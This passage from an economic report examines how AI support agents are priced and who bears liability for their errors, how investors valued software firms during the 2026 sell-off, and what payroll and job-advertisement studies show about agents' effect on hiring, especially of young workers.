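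The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only the airline and its customer. Whether a company in Air Canada's position can recover the money from its software supplier depends on their contract, and those contracts tend to favour the supplier. Zendesk's listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for business software, states that all fees are non-refundable except as required by law. Software warranties commonly promise that a product will work as its documentation describes, not that every answer will be right, and the contracts commonly cap what the supplier can owe.

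A vendor that took on the risk of errors would have to charge considerably more. Suppose one in every thousand settled questions contains an error that costs the company $500. The support desk would then have six errors a month, costing $3,000, which is half of what the company pays for Fin. To cover these losses, the vendor would have to add about 50 cents to the price of each resolution. It would also want to control the help articles and refund limits that affect how likely errors are, and many buyers would object to that.

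These contracts fall short of the sale of labour that Sequoia and Benioff describe. An outside firm that does a company's bookkeeping may be liable for negligent work and often carries insurance for it. The support vendors sell a result in that they don't charge when the agent obviously fails, but they leave the buyer responsible for most of what happens afterwards, as with software.

### How common each way of charging is

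The best evidence comes from vendors' own price lists, which cover only part of the market. Algomo, which sells an AI support agent, compared ten vendors, including itself, in early September 2026. Fin, Zendesk and Sierra charged by outcome, but only Fin published its price. Freshchat charged €45 per 100 sessions. Gorgias, Tidio and Chatbase included AI in their subscription tiers, and Algomo let customers cap its monthly charge. Decagon and Ada published no prices. In Algomo's wider comparison of eighteen vendors, seven published no prices.

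A competitor selected this small sample, which covers only one kind of work. Still, it suggests that outcome-based pricing is far from universal even in customer support, where results are relatively easy to define. Such pricing is spreading, and Constellation Research mentions recent moves towards it by Oracle, in industries such as healthcare and hospitality, and by Pegasystems, which sells software for automating business processes.

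Pure outcome-based pricing is rarer than the advertising suggests. Established vendors normally charge a subscription plus a fee for usage or results. HubSpot offers its agent only to customers on its more expensive subscriptions. Atlassian and Zendesk still charge for seats, and so does Fin if the buyer also wants its helpdesk software. Fin comes closest to pure outcome pricing when it works inside another company's helpdesk, but the buyer must still commit to a minimum number of outcomes.

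In Salesforce's May 2025 announcement of its credits, Sheryl Kingstone of the research firm 451 Research said that most businesses still preferred to buy technology through licences, although a growing number wanted prices tied to outcomes. Her statement about licences is fairly credible because Salesforce included it while promoting a new way of charging, but it is more than a year old.

Vendors go back to charging for usage when the work is harder to define. Fin sells a second agent, Operator, which analyses support conversations and builds automations for the staff who manage them. Operator runs on credits at one cent each, and longer analyses use more credits. Atlassian also charges credits for its general-purpose AI features, and according to its *How Rovo credits work*, the number depends on how complex the interaction is. Neither company offers a price for a good analysis, presumably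 because it would first have to agree with the customer on what counts as good.

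## How investors value agents and the software companies they threaten

The unit a contract charges for matters to a vendor's shareholders as well as its customers, because it determines how much of next year's revenue the vendor can count on. Investors have usually valued a SaaS company at a multiple of its annual recurring revenue, which is its current subscription revenue per year. At a multiple of six, a company with $100 million of recurring revenue is worth $600 million, even if it hasn't made a profit yet.

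### What a multiple assumes

The shortcut works as long as customers renew, cost little to serve and find it hard to leave. Salesforce still fits this description. On 31 October 2026, it had $33.6 billion of contracted revenue due within twelve months, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026). That is about 73% of the revenue it expects for the full financial year. To leave, a customer has to move years of records and retrain its sales staff.

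Metered revenue from agents is less secure than subscription revenue, and its margins are lower because every task uses computing. The support desk that pays $5,940 a month for Fin could cut its bill by 99%, to the minimum of $49.50, without breaking its commitment. Customers can also leave more easily, since a company can send half its questions to a rival's agent for a month and compare the results. But metered revenue can grow without a new contract, because customers pay more as they find more uses for the agent.

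A simple formula shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a firm earns revenue R this year at gross margin m, and each year keeps a fraction q of the previous year's revenue from the customers it already has. If investors want a return of r, those customers are worth

V = R × m ÷ (1 + r − q)

This calculation adds up the gross profit the firm receives at the end of each year. It ignores new customers and the cost of developing and selling the product, so it is only a rough guide to the price of a whole company. The table applies it to two invented firms, each with $100 million of revenue: a subscription firm with a gross margin of 80% and an agent firm with a gross margin of 55%. It assumes investors want a return of 10% a year.

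| Firm | Revenue kept each year | Value of existing customers | Multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription firm | 90% | $400 million | 4.0 |
| Agent firm | 75% | $157 million | 1.6 |
| Agent firm whose remaining customers use 20% more each year | 90% | $275 million | 2.8 |
| The same, but prices and costs both fall 20% a year | 72% | $145 million | 1.4 |
| Agent firm whose remaining customers use 40% more each year for five years | 105%, then 90% | $446 million | 4.5 |

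Renewal rates account for more of the gap in value between the first two firms than margins do. An 80% margin would raise the agent firm's value to $229 million, while a 90% renewal rate would raise it to $275 million.

The last row shows why an investor might still pay more for the agent firm. If the customers who stay keep giving it more work, the growth in revenue from them can outweigh both the low margin and the loss of other customers. But no contract guarantees that growth, and competition can undo it. After HubSpot began charging per resolution, for example, its agent had to handle about three times as many conversations to earn the same amount.

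### The fall of early 2026

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plugins for Cowork, its agent for office work. A plugin tells the agent how to do a particular kind of work and which tools and data to use. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reported 11 plugins, for jobs including sales, finance, legal work and customer support.

Software shares fell within days. SmartBrief's *Claude Cowork spooks software investors* named Thomson Reuters, LegalZoom, Salesforce and Wolters Kluwer among the companies hit. It also reported that Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, told Reuters that AI tools were "threatening the traditional model of charging per software user".

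Investors reacted strongly to the plugins, even though no customers had cancelled software contracts because of them, because they were worried about renewals several years away. More than a third of the subscription firm's $400 million value in the table comes from gross profit earned after the fifth year. If investors lower their estimate of its renewal rate from 90% to 85%, its value drops by 20% to $320 million, even though this year's revenue hasn't changed. Strong current results therefore do little to reassure them.

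The reason Salesforce should suffer is less obvious. One of Anthropic's own examples, which ITPro describes, connects the agent to a company's customer records and teaches it how the company sells. Salesforce keeps those records. According to an analysis published by Goldman Sachs, investors reason that if people work through agents, the older programs could become "passive data stores" with less power over prices. The customer would still renew, but might pay for storage instead of a seat for every salesperson. That lowers q in the formula, as a cancellation does.

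By mid-February the fear had spread beyond software. In *The AI Scare Trade Moves From Software to the Entire Economy*, Batra (2026), the chief investment officer of an advisory firm, described similar falls in insurance, wealth management, commercial property and logistics, each after an AI product launch or the expectation of one. The sell-off spread from software to logistics within a fortnight, which looks partly like panic, because investors can't have worked out how agents would affect so many industries in that time.

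Software shares recovered some of their losses after 24 February, when Anthropic announced software companies as partners. Investors had also begun to separate the companies at risk from the rest. Saxo's *The AI stress test for software* (2026) judged that the most exposed companies sell specialised tools by the seat for work an agent can finish by itself, and that the least exposed hold trusted data or a customer's main records. In April American Century's *[Software] Apocalypse Now?* (2026) made much the same distinction and suggested that the broad fall had created bargains. Both firms have an interest in persuading clients that choosing shares carefully pays.

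The recovery did not last for Salesforce. Its shares were down about 27% for the year after its results on 2 December, according to *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026). By Saxo's reasoning, Salesforce should have been among the safer companies because it keeps customers' main records.

### What a share-price reaction can show

Green, Li and Papanikolaou (2026) found in *Generative AI Product Displacement Risk* that firms whose products are easier to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the plugins, according to Borri and colleagues. Such firms would include sellers of legal databases or online courses as well as software companies. This is consistent with Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer, which sell professional information, being among the companies hit.

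Studies of this kind usually start by subtracting the effect of the whole market from each company's share price move. Suppose a company's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% and the shares fall 8%, the market accounts for 1.2 points of the fall, and the other 6.8 points are the abnormal return. Researchers then check whether abnormal returns were worse for firms more exposed to AI agents. This comparison is far more informative than the raw fall, but it can still mislead if the exposed firms differ in some other way. For example, companies with digital products often depend on profits far in the future, so a rise in interest rates in the same week would hurt their shares more than a brick maker's.

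The earlier launch of ChatGPT had the opposite effect on a different set of firms. In a talk for the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), the economist Gregor Schubert described his study of the launch with Andrea Eisfeldt and Miao Ben Zhang. They scored the tasks in each occupation by whether generative AI could raise productivity on them by at least 50%, then calculated each firm's exposure from its mix of occupations. Over the two weeks after the launch, shares of the most exposed firms beat those of the least exposed by 0.4% a day, or about 4% in all. The gains were larger at firms that already had valuable data.

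The two results are compatible because Schubert and colleagues ask whether AI can help a firm's workers, while Green and colleagues ask whether it might displace the firm's products. A software company can score highly on both measures. It may spend less on programmers while its customers need fewer seats, and its share price reflects investors' estimate of the net effect. Software companies' shares did not rise in early 2026, although they should have if investors had considered only the wages agents could save these companies.

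Schubert distinguishes between a firm's exposure to AI, its adoption of AI, and the value it eventually gets from AI. A share price reflects investors' predictions about that value. These predictions contain some information. By the end of 2024, the more exposed firms were much more likely to mention generative AI skills in their job advertisements.

Borri and colleagues find something similar for agents. They estimate an "agentic beta" for each listed company, which measures how its shares move in weeks when the use of agents on OpenRouter grows unusually fast, after accounting for movements in the overall market. A company whose beta is one standard deviation higher is 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its regulatory filings over the next six months. The difference is modest, and each beta rests on at most 26 weeks of data, but the betas shouldn't predict filings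 at all if they were only noise.

Fears of displacement can also prove right in the long run. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, compared the technology that firms describe in their annual reports with the inventions other firms had patented. Firms facing more displacement by this measure had significantly lower profits, and their revenue and employment declined. This evidence gives some support to investors' worry, although it concerns new technology in general, and patented inventions are very different from plugins.

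Share prices may exaggerate how much profit investors expect to move from software companies to AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that people buy AI shares partly as insurance against being displaced by AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to stall or to take over much office work. An AI company's share pays $200 if AI takes over and nothing if it stalls, while a software company's share does the reverse. If investors expect to lose income when AI takes over, a dollar is worth more to them in that case, say $1.20, and only 80 cents if AI stalls. They would pay $120 for the AI share and $80 for the software share, even though each pays $100 on average.

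The paper's argument concerns AI shares, and the software half of that example extends it. The extension agrees with older finance research, cited in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which found that the risk of displacement affects share prices. No one knows how large this effect was in early 2026, but it would be a mistake to count all the value that software shares lost as profit investors expected agents to take.

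### Agents in Salesforce's accounts

Salesforce offers the best evidence of actual revenue, because it sells both seats and agents and has to publish its results. For the quarter to October 2025, Salesforce (2025) reported more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its agent product, up 330% in a year. Subscription and support revenue for the same quarter was $9.7 billion, or almost $39 billion annualized, so Agentforce still made up little more than 1% of the subscription business despite its rapid growth.

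Salesforce more often advertises a larger figure, which adds Data 360, its product for combining a customer's data, to Agentforce. Together they had nearly $1.4 billion of recurring revenue in that quarter, more than half of it from Data 360, which isn't an agent. The combined figure had reached about $3.9 billion before the latest results, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). In August Salesforce said Agentforce alone had grown 240%.

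Salesforce had closed 18,500 Agentforce deals by October 2025, but about 9,500 of them were paid. Half a billion dollars in annual revenue works out to around $53,000 per paid deal, which is roughly the salary of one support worker, so most customers had evidently not replaced a department.

Salesforce published its results for the quarter to October on 2 December 2026. According to Faisal, it left out Agentforce's revenue after reporting it for four quarters in a row. Instead, the company reported 7.2 billion "agentic work units", the tasks its AI agents and features had completed, compared with a recalculated 4 billion in the previous quarter.

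Work units measure how much the software does, but not what customers paid for it. At Agentforce's list price of 10 cents an action, 7.2 billion actions would bring in $720 million a quarter, or $2.9 billion a year. Press reports of Agentforce's revenue in mid-2026 vary, but even the highest figure Faisal gives is about $1.5 billion a year. Recent growth could explain some of the difference, but discounts and AI features included in ordinary licences probably explain more. The recalculation also makes the count hard to compare with Salesforce's earlier figures.

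Semafor, which first noticed the missing figure, observed that companies tend to drop a measure when it stops helping their story. A more innocent explanation is that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in its licences, and when a customer pays a flat fee per user, nobody can say precisely how much of it is for the agent. Both explanations can be true. If agents mainly help Salesforce keep and raise its seat revenue, they behave like a feature of the software, and Salesforce was never going to keep reporting the separate figure that investors wanted.

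Salesforce's total revenue, which is harder to obscure, rose 13% to $11.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), but $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, revenue grew about 8%, compared with 9% in the same quarter of 2025. Fin, which Salesforce acquired in September, must account for a little of the remaining growth. So the company's overall growth rate stayed about the same in a year when Agentforce's revenue more than tripled. Either agent revenue is still too small to affect overall growth, or Salesforce is losing elsewhere what it gains from agents, and the published figures don't show which.

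Wheatley (2026) called the quarter stellar in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. Earnings per share rose 13% even though net income fell 2.5%, because there were about 14% fewer shares. Investors cared more about the forecast, and the shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Salesforce expects revenue of between $12.14 billion and $12.29 billion next quarter, and the midpoint is 1% below the $12.34 billion that analysts had predicted.

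A 1% shortfall can do that much damage only if it changes what investors expect for years afterwards. In a standard formula, a company is worth next year's cash flow divided by the return investors want minus the cash flow's expected growth rate. If investors want 10% and expect growth of 5% forever, the company is worth 20 times next year's cash flow. If they expect 4.4% instead, it is worth just under 18 times, nearly 11% less. Faisal reports that Salesforce expects growth in its contracted revenue for the next twelve months to slow from 14% to roughly 9%, which gave investors a specific reason to lower their expectations.

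### What an agent start-up's revenue includes

Investors in private companies such as Sierra have less information, because these companies choose which figures to publish. Many report annual recurring revenue, a term from SaaS. But a company that charges for results, as Sierra does, has no yearly subscriptions to add up, so it has to estimate the figure from recent use.

Estimates of annual revenue based on a single month can vary greatly with the month chosen. Suppose an agent company earns $1 million a month from online shops, but $2.5 million in December, their busiest month. Multiplying December's revenue by twelve gives $30 million, but the company earned only $13.5 million over the year. An investor who pays 20 times the $30 million estimate pays $600 million, or about 44 times what the company earned that year. The method is still tempting because the latest month may be a better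 guide than the past year's total when a company really is growing quickly.

A recurring revenue figure may include contracts whose agents haven't started work, or count sales through a partner without deducting the partner's share. It doesn't show what it costs to serve customers, or how much of the work the company's own staff finish by hand. Before applying a SaaS multiple, an investor should ask how much revenue customers have committed to, how much came from use above that commitment, and what last year's customers are spending now.

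A start-up's reported valuation usually overstates what the company is worth. If investors pay $100 million for 5% of a start-up, newspapers will call it a $2 billion company. But those investors normally get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, so their shares are worth more than the founders' and the company is worth less than $2 billion. *Hedging the Singularity* adds that founders and early investors hold much of the AI equity that matters. Few people can buy that equity, and even fewer can bet against it.

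A buyer who pays a high multiple is also betting on fast growth. Suppose the $2 billion company has $50 million of recurring revenue, a multiple of 40. If its investors want a return of 25% a year, the company must be worth $6.1 billion after five years. If buyers then pay four times revenue, as for the subscription firm in the table, it will need revenue of about $1.5 billion, which means almost doubling every year. To earn that at 99 cents per resolved question, it would have to resolve more than four million questions a day, or more than eight million at HubSpot's price of 50 cents.

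## Whether buying agents means hiring fewer people

People used to answer most of the questions that agents now resolve, so much of the growth investors hope for would have to come from money companies now spend on wages. Vendors encourage buyers to think of it this way. Huang, for example, expects companies to have workforces made up of both licensed AI agents and hired people.

A manager with a backlog of support questions can advertise a job or extend the contract with an agent's vendor, and can pay for either from the same budget. "Hiring software" is a reasonable description of that choice, but once the work starts, an agent has little in common with an employee.

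### What an employee has that an agent lacks

An agent has no wage, notice period or career. A shop can run a thousand copies on the morning of a product recall and switch them off that night. Recruiting extra staff would take weeks, and in many countries the shop would owe them notice or severance pay when it let them go. Because firms can stop using agents so easily, they will probably try them on work they would hesitate to hire a person for.

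Copying an agent also copies its mistakes. If one of fifty support workers misunderstands the returns policy, about 2% of customers hear the wrong answer, and a colleague may notice. An agent with the same misunderstanding may give the wrong answer to every customer who asks. But a correction also reaches every copy at once, which is rarely true of a memo to staff.

Employees learn how a firm works by working there, and they take that knowledge with them when they leave. An agent improves when its vendor updates the model or somebody writes better instructions, but answering routine questions never turns it into a team leader who knows why the rules exist. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experienced staff turn what they know into the data that trains their replacements. Staff who see this coming have a reason to keep their most useful knowledge to themselves.

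An employer usually has to pay for mistakes made by either its employees or its AI agents. But an employee who might lose a job or a promotion has a reason to take care. With an agent, the buyer relies on the vendor's incentives, and the support contracts described earlier mostly reward vendors for closing conversations.

Workers would often prefer an agent that acts more like a colleague. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in their own occupations. On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. In 45.2% of occupations, however, they most often wanted an equal partnership with the agent.

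### How tax systems treat wages and software

Employers usually pay a tax on wages that they don't pay on software. In the United States, this tax is 7.65% of most wages and funds Social Security and Medicare. A firm can deduct both wages and an agent's fees from its taxable profit as ordinary business expenses.

In the earlier support desk example, a human reply costs $5. If the $5 consists entirely of wages and payroll tax, abolishing the tax would cut it to $4.64, still more than four times Fin's 99 cents. The tax could change the buyer's decision only where the agent's total cost, including the cost of checking and errors, is already close to the person's.

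Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* that most European countries tax income from labour at a higher rate than income from capital. Only part of that difference affects a buyer's choice between an agent and an employee, because employees pay some of the tax on labour themselves, and some of an agent's price goes on the salaries of the vendor's engineers, which are also taxed as labour.

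American tax law also favours investment in software. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's lifetime return that goes in tax. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of software at once, which cut the estimated rate on packaged software bought by a corporation from 20.2% to 1.8%. A firm that rents an agent isn't making that investment, so vendors probably benefit more. Their rate on research and development fell from −28.5% to −47.2%, and a negative rate means the tax system adds to the return. But the estimated rate on a corporation's investment in its own staff's skills is also 1.8%, so if American tax law is biased against workers, the bias is in the taxes on wages.

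Economists disagree about whether the United States taxes labour too heavily relative to capital. Bastani and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which Acemoglu and co-authors argue that it does, and that firms automate too much as a result. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, makes the related argument that AI models are taxed as capital while doing the work of labour. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, rejects the premise that the tax code undertaxes capital.

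Agents could strain public finances even without causing unemployment. Bastani and colleagues' model assumes that everyone stays in work. In its main scenario, automation raises the EU's output by 12% but worsens its budget deficit by nearly 1% of output. This happens because more income goes to lightly taxed capital while spending on public services keeps up with demand. If governments instead hold services at their current level, the deficit improves by 1.5% of output.

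### Where the saved work shows up

An agent that takes over work can affect people in several ways, some of which are hard to see in the usual statistics.

| What the firm does | Who is affected | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses staff | Current employees | Layoff announcements and unemployment figures |
| Leaves posts empty when people quit | Applicants, especially young ones | Fewer job advertisements and new hires |
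| Ends or shrinks an outsourcing contract | Freelancers or another firm's staff, often abroad | The supplier's payroll |
| Keeps its staff and handles more work | People it would otherwise have hired as it grew | Output per worker |
| Gives agents work that nobody did before | Nobody directly, though someone may have to review it | Spending on agents, with no fall in staff |

Dismissals get the most attention. Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger were among the companies that announced AI-related job cuts in 2026 (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Some of these cuts removed jobs that the companies considered redundant, while others freed up money to spend on AI. A company that dismisses people to pay for computing has cut jobs because of AI, but agents may not be doing the work those people did.

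Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults. About 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found jobs that AI created and 9% had received promotions linked to it. The poll must understate the losses, because it excluded anyone who had lost a job and was still looking for another.

Employers also seem to overestimate their own headcount cuts. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) describes a survey in which 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

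Outsourced work is the easiest to cut because a firm can stop commissioning a freelancer without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform, where the number of writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study that found freelance demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. At its release, ChatGPT was only a chatbot, so customers either did the writing themselves with its help or hired someone else who used it.

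### How much more work would keep everyone busy

If agents take over a share a of the work, and the rest takes people as long as before, the number of staff stays the same only if the total amount of work grows by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

If a help desk receives 10,000 questions a month and AI agents handle 60% of them, 4,000 are left for people. The company would need all its current staff only if the number of questions rose to 25,000, or 2.5 times the current level. If agents handled 80%, the number would have to rise fivefold, to 50,000.

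The questions left to people may be harder than average, which protects some jobs. If people still handle 40% of questions, and each takes 40% longer than the average question used to, they work 56% of the original hours. The volume of questions then has to grow to only about 1.8 times its original level to bring those hours back to where they were.

If agents handle 60% of a desk's questions, the volume doesn't rise, and the remaining questions are no harder, a desk with 100 people needs 40. The company may not have to dismiss anyone to get there. If 40% of the staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it has 60 people after one year and 36 after two, so it will have to hire four. Layoff figures don't include the people it would otherwise have hired.

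At Fin's price, the agent in the earlier example cuts the average cost of a question from $5 to about $2.59. For the number of questions to rise 2.5 times as a result, each 1% fall in cost would have to bring about 1.4% more questions. This is unlikely in customer support, because customers ask for help when something goes wrong, whatever it costs the firm to answer. Such growth is more plausible for work that firms ration because of its cost, such as writing software or chasing small unpaid bills.

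### Fewer advertisements at exposed firms

Borri and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about agents in particular. They tested whether the agentic betas they estimated from share prices also predict how many jobs companies advertise. A company has a high beta if its shares tended to rise in weeks when the use of agents on OpenRouter grew quickly.

The job advertisements come from Lightcast, which collects them from job boards and employers' websites. Borri and colleagues matched 34.8 million advertisements, posted between January 2022 and July 2026, to 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries. The average company posted about 334 a month. For each company, they compared the average number of advertisements per month over the following months with the average over the previous three, controlling for industry and for characteristics such as size, sales growth and profitability.

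A company whose beta was one standard deviation higher had 2.11% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine. One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average company and one more exposed than five sixths of the others. For the average company, the six-month figure is about 42 fewer advertisements out of 2,000. Exposure to AI use in general, which includes chatbots, predicted no significant fall once exposure to agents was taken into account.

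A company's prospects might affect both its share price and its hiring, so Borri and colleagues also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. This version of Anthropic's programming agent could work for longer without supervision. They fixed each company's beta three days before the release, so that the market's reaction couldn't affect the measure, and compared later job advertisements with those from July to September. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 4.73% lower growth in advertisements over six months and 4.33% lower growth over nine.

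From January 2024 until the release, there was no significant difference in job advertising between more and less exposed companies. In every month afterwards, up to June 2026, the more exposed companies advertised fewer jobs than would be expected from the less exposed ones. When Borri and colleagues compared advertisements for the same occupation at different companies, the difference was smaller, at 3.28% over six months.

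Junior jobs account for most of the lower growth in job advertisements. After controlling for exposure to AI in general, growth was 4.54% lower per standard deviation for non-senior jobs and 0.39% lower for senior jobs, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Advertisements asking for less than six years' experience also grew more slowly, while those asking for six or more did not. Growth was hardly lower for jobs that mention using AI tools, but these were only 2.3% of the total.

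Advertised wages didn't fall over six months and, if anything, rose by an insignificant 0.6%. But the measure averages the pay in all of a company's advertisements, so it would also rise if the company stopped advertising its worst-paid junior jobs, even if no job paid more than before.

### What the betas might be measuring

Job advertisements are a poor measure of how many people a company employs. One advertisement may cover several openings, or an opening the company is in no hurry to fill. Companies also advertise less when fewer people quit. Workers who are nervous about AI may well stay in their jobs, and advertisements would then fall while employment stayed the same. The sample includes only publicly listed companies and 18% of the advertisements in the database.

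The results also compare companies with one another, so they don't show that agents reduced the total number of openings. Nine months after the release, job advertisements had risen by about 7% at the least exposed quarter of companies and fallen by about 1% at the most exposed quarter, so the gap came mostly from growth at the least exposed companies.

The share-price betas used for the event study are a bigger problem. They come from April to September 2025, when agents were still a small part of OpenRouter's traffic. Agentic tokens went from 0.6 trillion in April to 1.5 trillion in May and back to 0.8 trillion in June. A few large customers starting or stopping use could cause swings like these, and there is no obvious reason why a hospital group's shares should respond. With 26 weeks of data, some companies will appear to respond by chance. Chance alone would make any relationship with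 hiring harder to find, so the more serious possibility is that the betas measure something real other than agents.

Some of the detailed results suggest that job advertisements fell for reasons other than agents doing the work. Claude Code writes software, but after its release there was no clear fall in advertisements at high-technology and telecom companies. The largest fall was in healthcare, at 6.71% per standard deviation. Advertisements for production and transport jobs fell by about as much as those for office and professional jobs, even though agents can't drive lorries. Differences between such broad groups are imprecise, but if agents were doing the work, one would expect larger falls in computer-based jobs. Standard scores of how much of each occupation AI could do also didn't help to predict which advertisements fell.

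Borri and colleagues also estimated separate betas for open-weight and closed models, and found that only the betas for closed models predict fewer job advertisements. They infer that the most capable models drive the effect. The difference may also result from how different customers use OpenRouter, since weekly growth in agentic use of open-weight models is almost uncorrelated with growth in agentic use of closed ones.

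Something other than Claude Code's release could explain the timing. The federal government shut down two days later, for example, and companies that depend on federal money may have had unusual betas. Still, any rival explanation has to account for a difference that began in October 2025, lasted at least nine months, mainly affected junior jobs and was unrelated to exposure to AI in general. The study is fairly good evidence that companies whose shares rose with the use of agents then advertised fewer junior jobs, but much weaker evidence that agents were doing those jobs.

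### Young workers before and after agents

Payroll data avoid the problem with advertisements. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP. According to GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, the sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and employment in the occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

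Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse, with employment in highly exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of similarly aged workers in less exposed ones. Their employment fell by about 11% in the highly exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the latter. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

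That last pattern fits the idea that agents replace workers and assistants don't, but the timing fits less well. The gap was already 15% in July 2025, when agents accounted for only 8% of OpenRouter's tokens. Most of the gap therefore opened before agents were widely used, so chatbots, assistants or something other than AI are more likely causes than agents.

Interest rates are the leading alternative explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT, when rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for firms' exposure to rates or leave out technology companies. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks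 when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used government records by industry to check whether young workers had seen similar job losses before. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. Relative to older workers and to other industries, young people's employment in exposed industries has recently fallen by about 16%. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% and 18% after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI was available. But older workers in these industries also lost jobs in those recessions, while this time their employment seems to have held steady. In a separate household survey, the recent fall is either 12% or 2%, depending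 on how Meng and Chen weight the data. They conclude that the evidence isn't enough to attribute the decline to AI.

Research on the labour market as a whole mostly finds little effect of AI on employment. The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Meng and Chen note that in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no decline in early careers that they could link to workplaces adopting AI.

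AI can change work inside firms even when its overall effect on jobs is small. Borri and colleagues report that Hampole, Papanikolaou and co-authors (2026) found that AI lowers demand for the tasks it can do, but that much of the effect on jobs is offset because workers move to other tasks and the firms that adopt AI grow. That growth helps workers in general less if it comes at a rival's expense. A support company that uses agents might win enough business to keep all its staff, while the company that lost the business lets people go.

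### An assistant can reduce hiring too

The strongest causal evidence concerns GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions while a programmer writes. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to store and manage their code. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

In this sample, the firms that chose to adopt AI early were larger and already hiring more, so simply comparing them with the others would make Copilot appear to increase hiring. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of contract reviews. A large firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers meet on a fixed schedule to review its GitHub contract, and adding Copilot at that meeting is much easier than arranging another. The firms set these schedules before Copilot existed, so whether a review fell early or late should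 be unrelated to their hiring plans.

A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The review changed the adoption decision at only a minority of firms, so the effect on those firms must be much larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut these firms' quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff didn't change, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

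The firms didn't dismiss more people, and their technical headcount didn't change noticeably within a year. They made sixteen fewer hires a quarter, only about 0.2% of an average workforce of 8,000. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady, though firms began to choose people with more experience and higher degrees.

Copilot left a programmer in charge of every task, and firms still hired fewer juniors. This complicates the expectation that agents replace workers while assistants support them. If an assistant lets ten engineers do the work of eleven, the firm can do without the eleventh, whether or not it regards the software as labour. Agents may well have a larger effect, but a fall in hiring doesn't by itself show that software has taken over whole tasks from workers.

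The estimates cover large firms between 2023 and mid-2025, and some of the juniors those firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. However, Meng and Chen cite Baird and co-authors (2026), who associate the same product, Copilot, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. Raymond and Dillon find that early adopters were already hiring more, which is one possible explanation for the difference.

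### Companies that changed their minds

Company announcements are hard to interpret. In February 2024, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time support agents. In 2025 it started recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg News that the company had gone too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs, as Bussewitz reports.

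Headlines made both statements sound more dramatic than they were. The first was an estimate of work done, and because Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside firms, any saving would have appeared mainly as smaller contracts. The second was an admission of having gone too far, but that doesn't mean Klarna gave up on the chatbot. A company can recruit people for difficult or delicate cases and still leave most questions to software.

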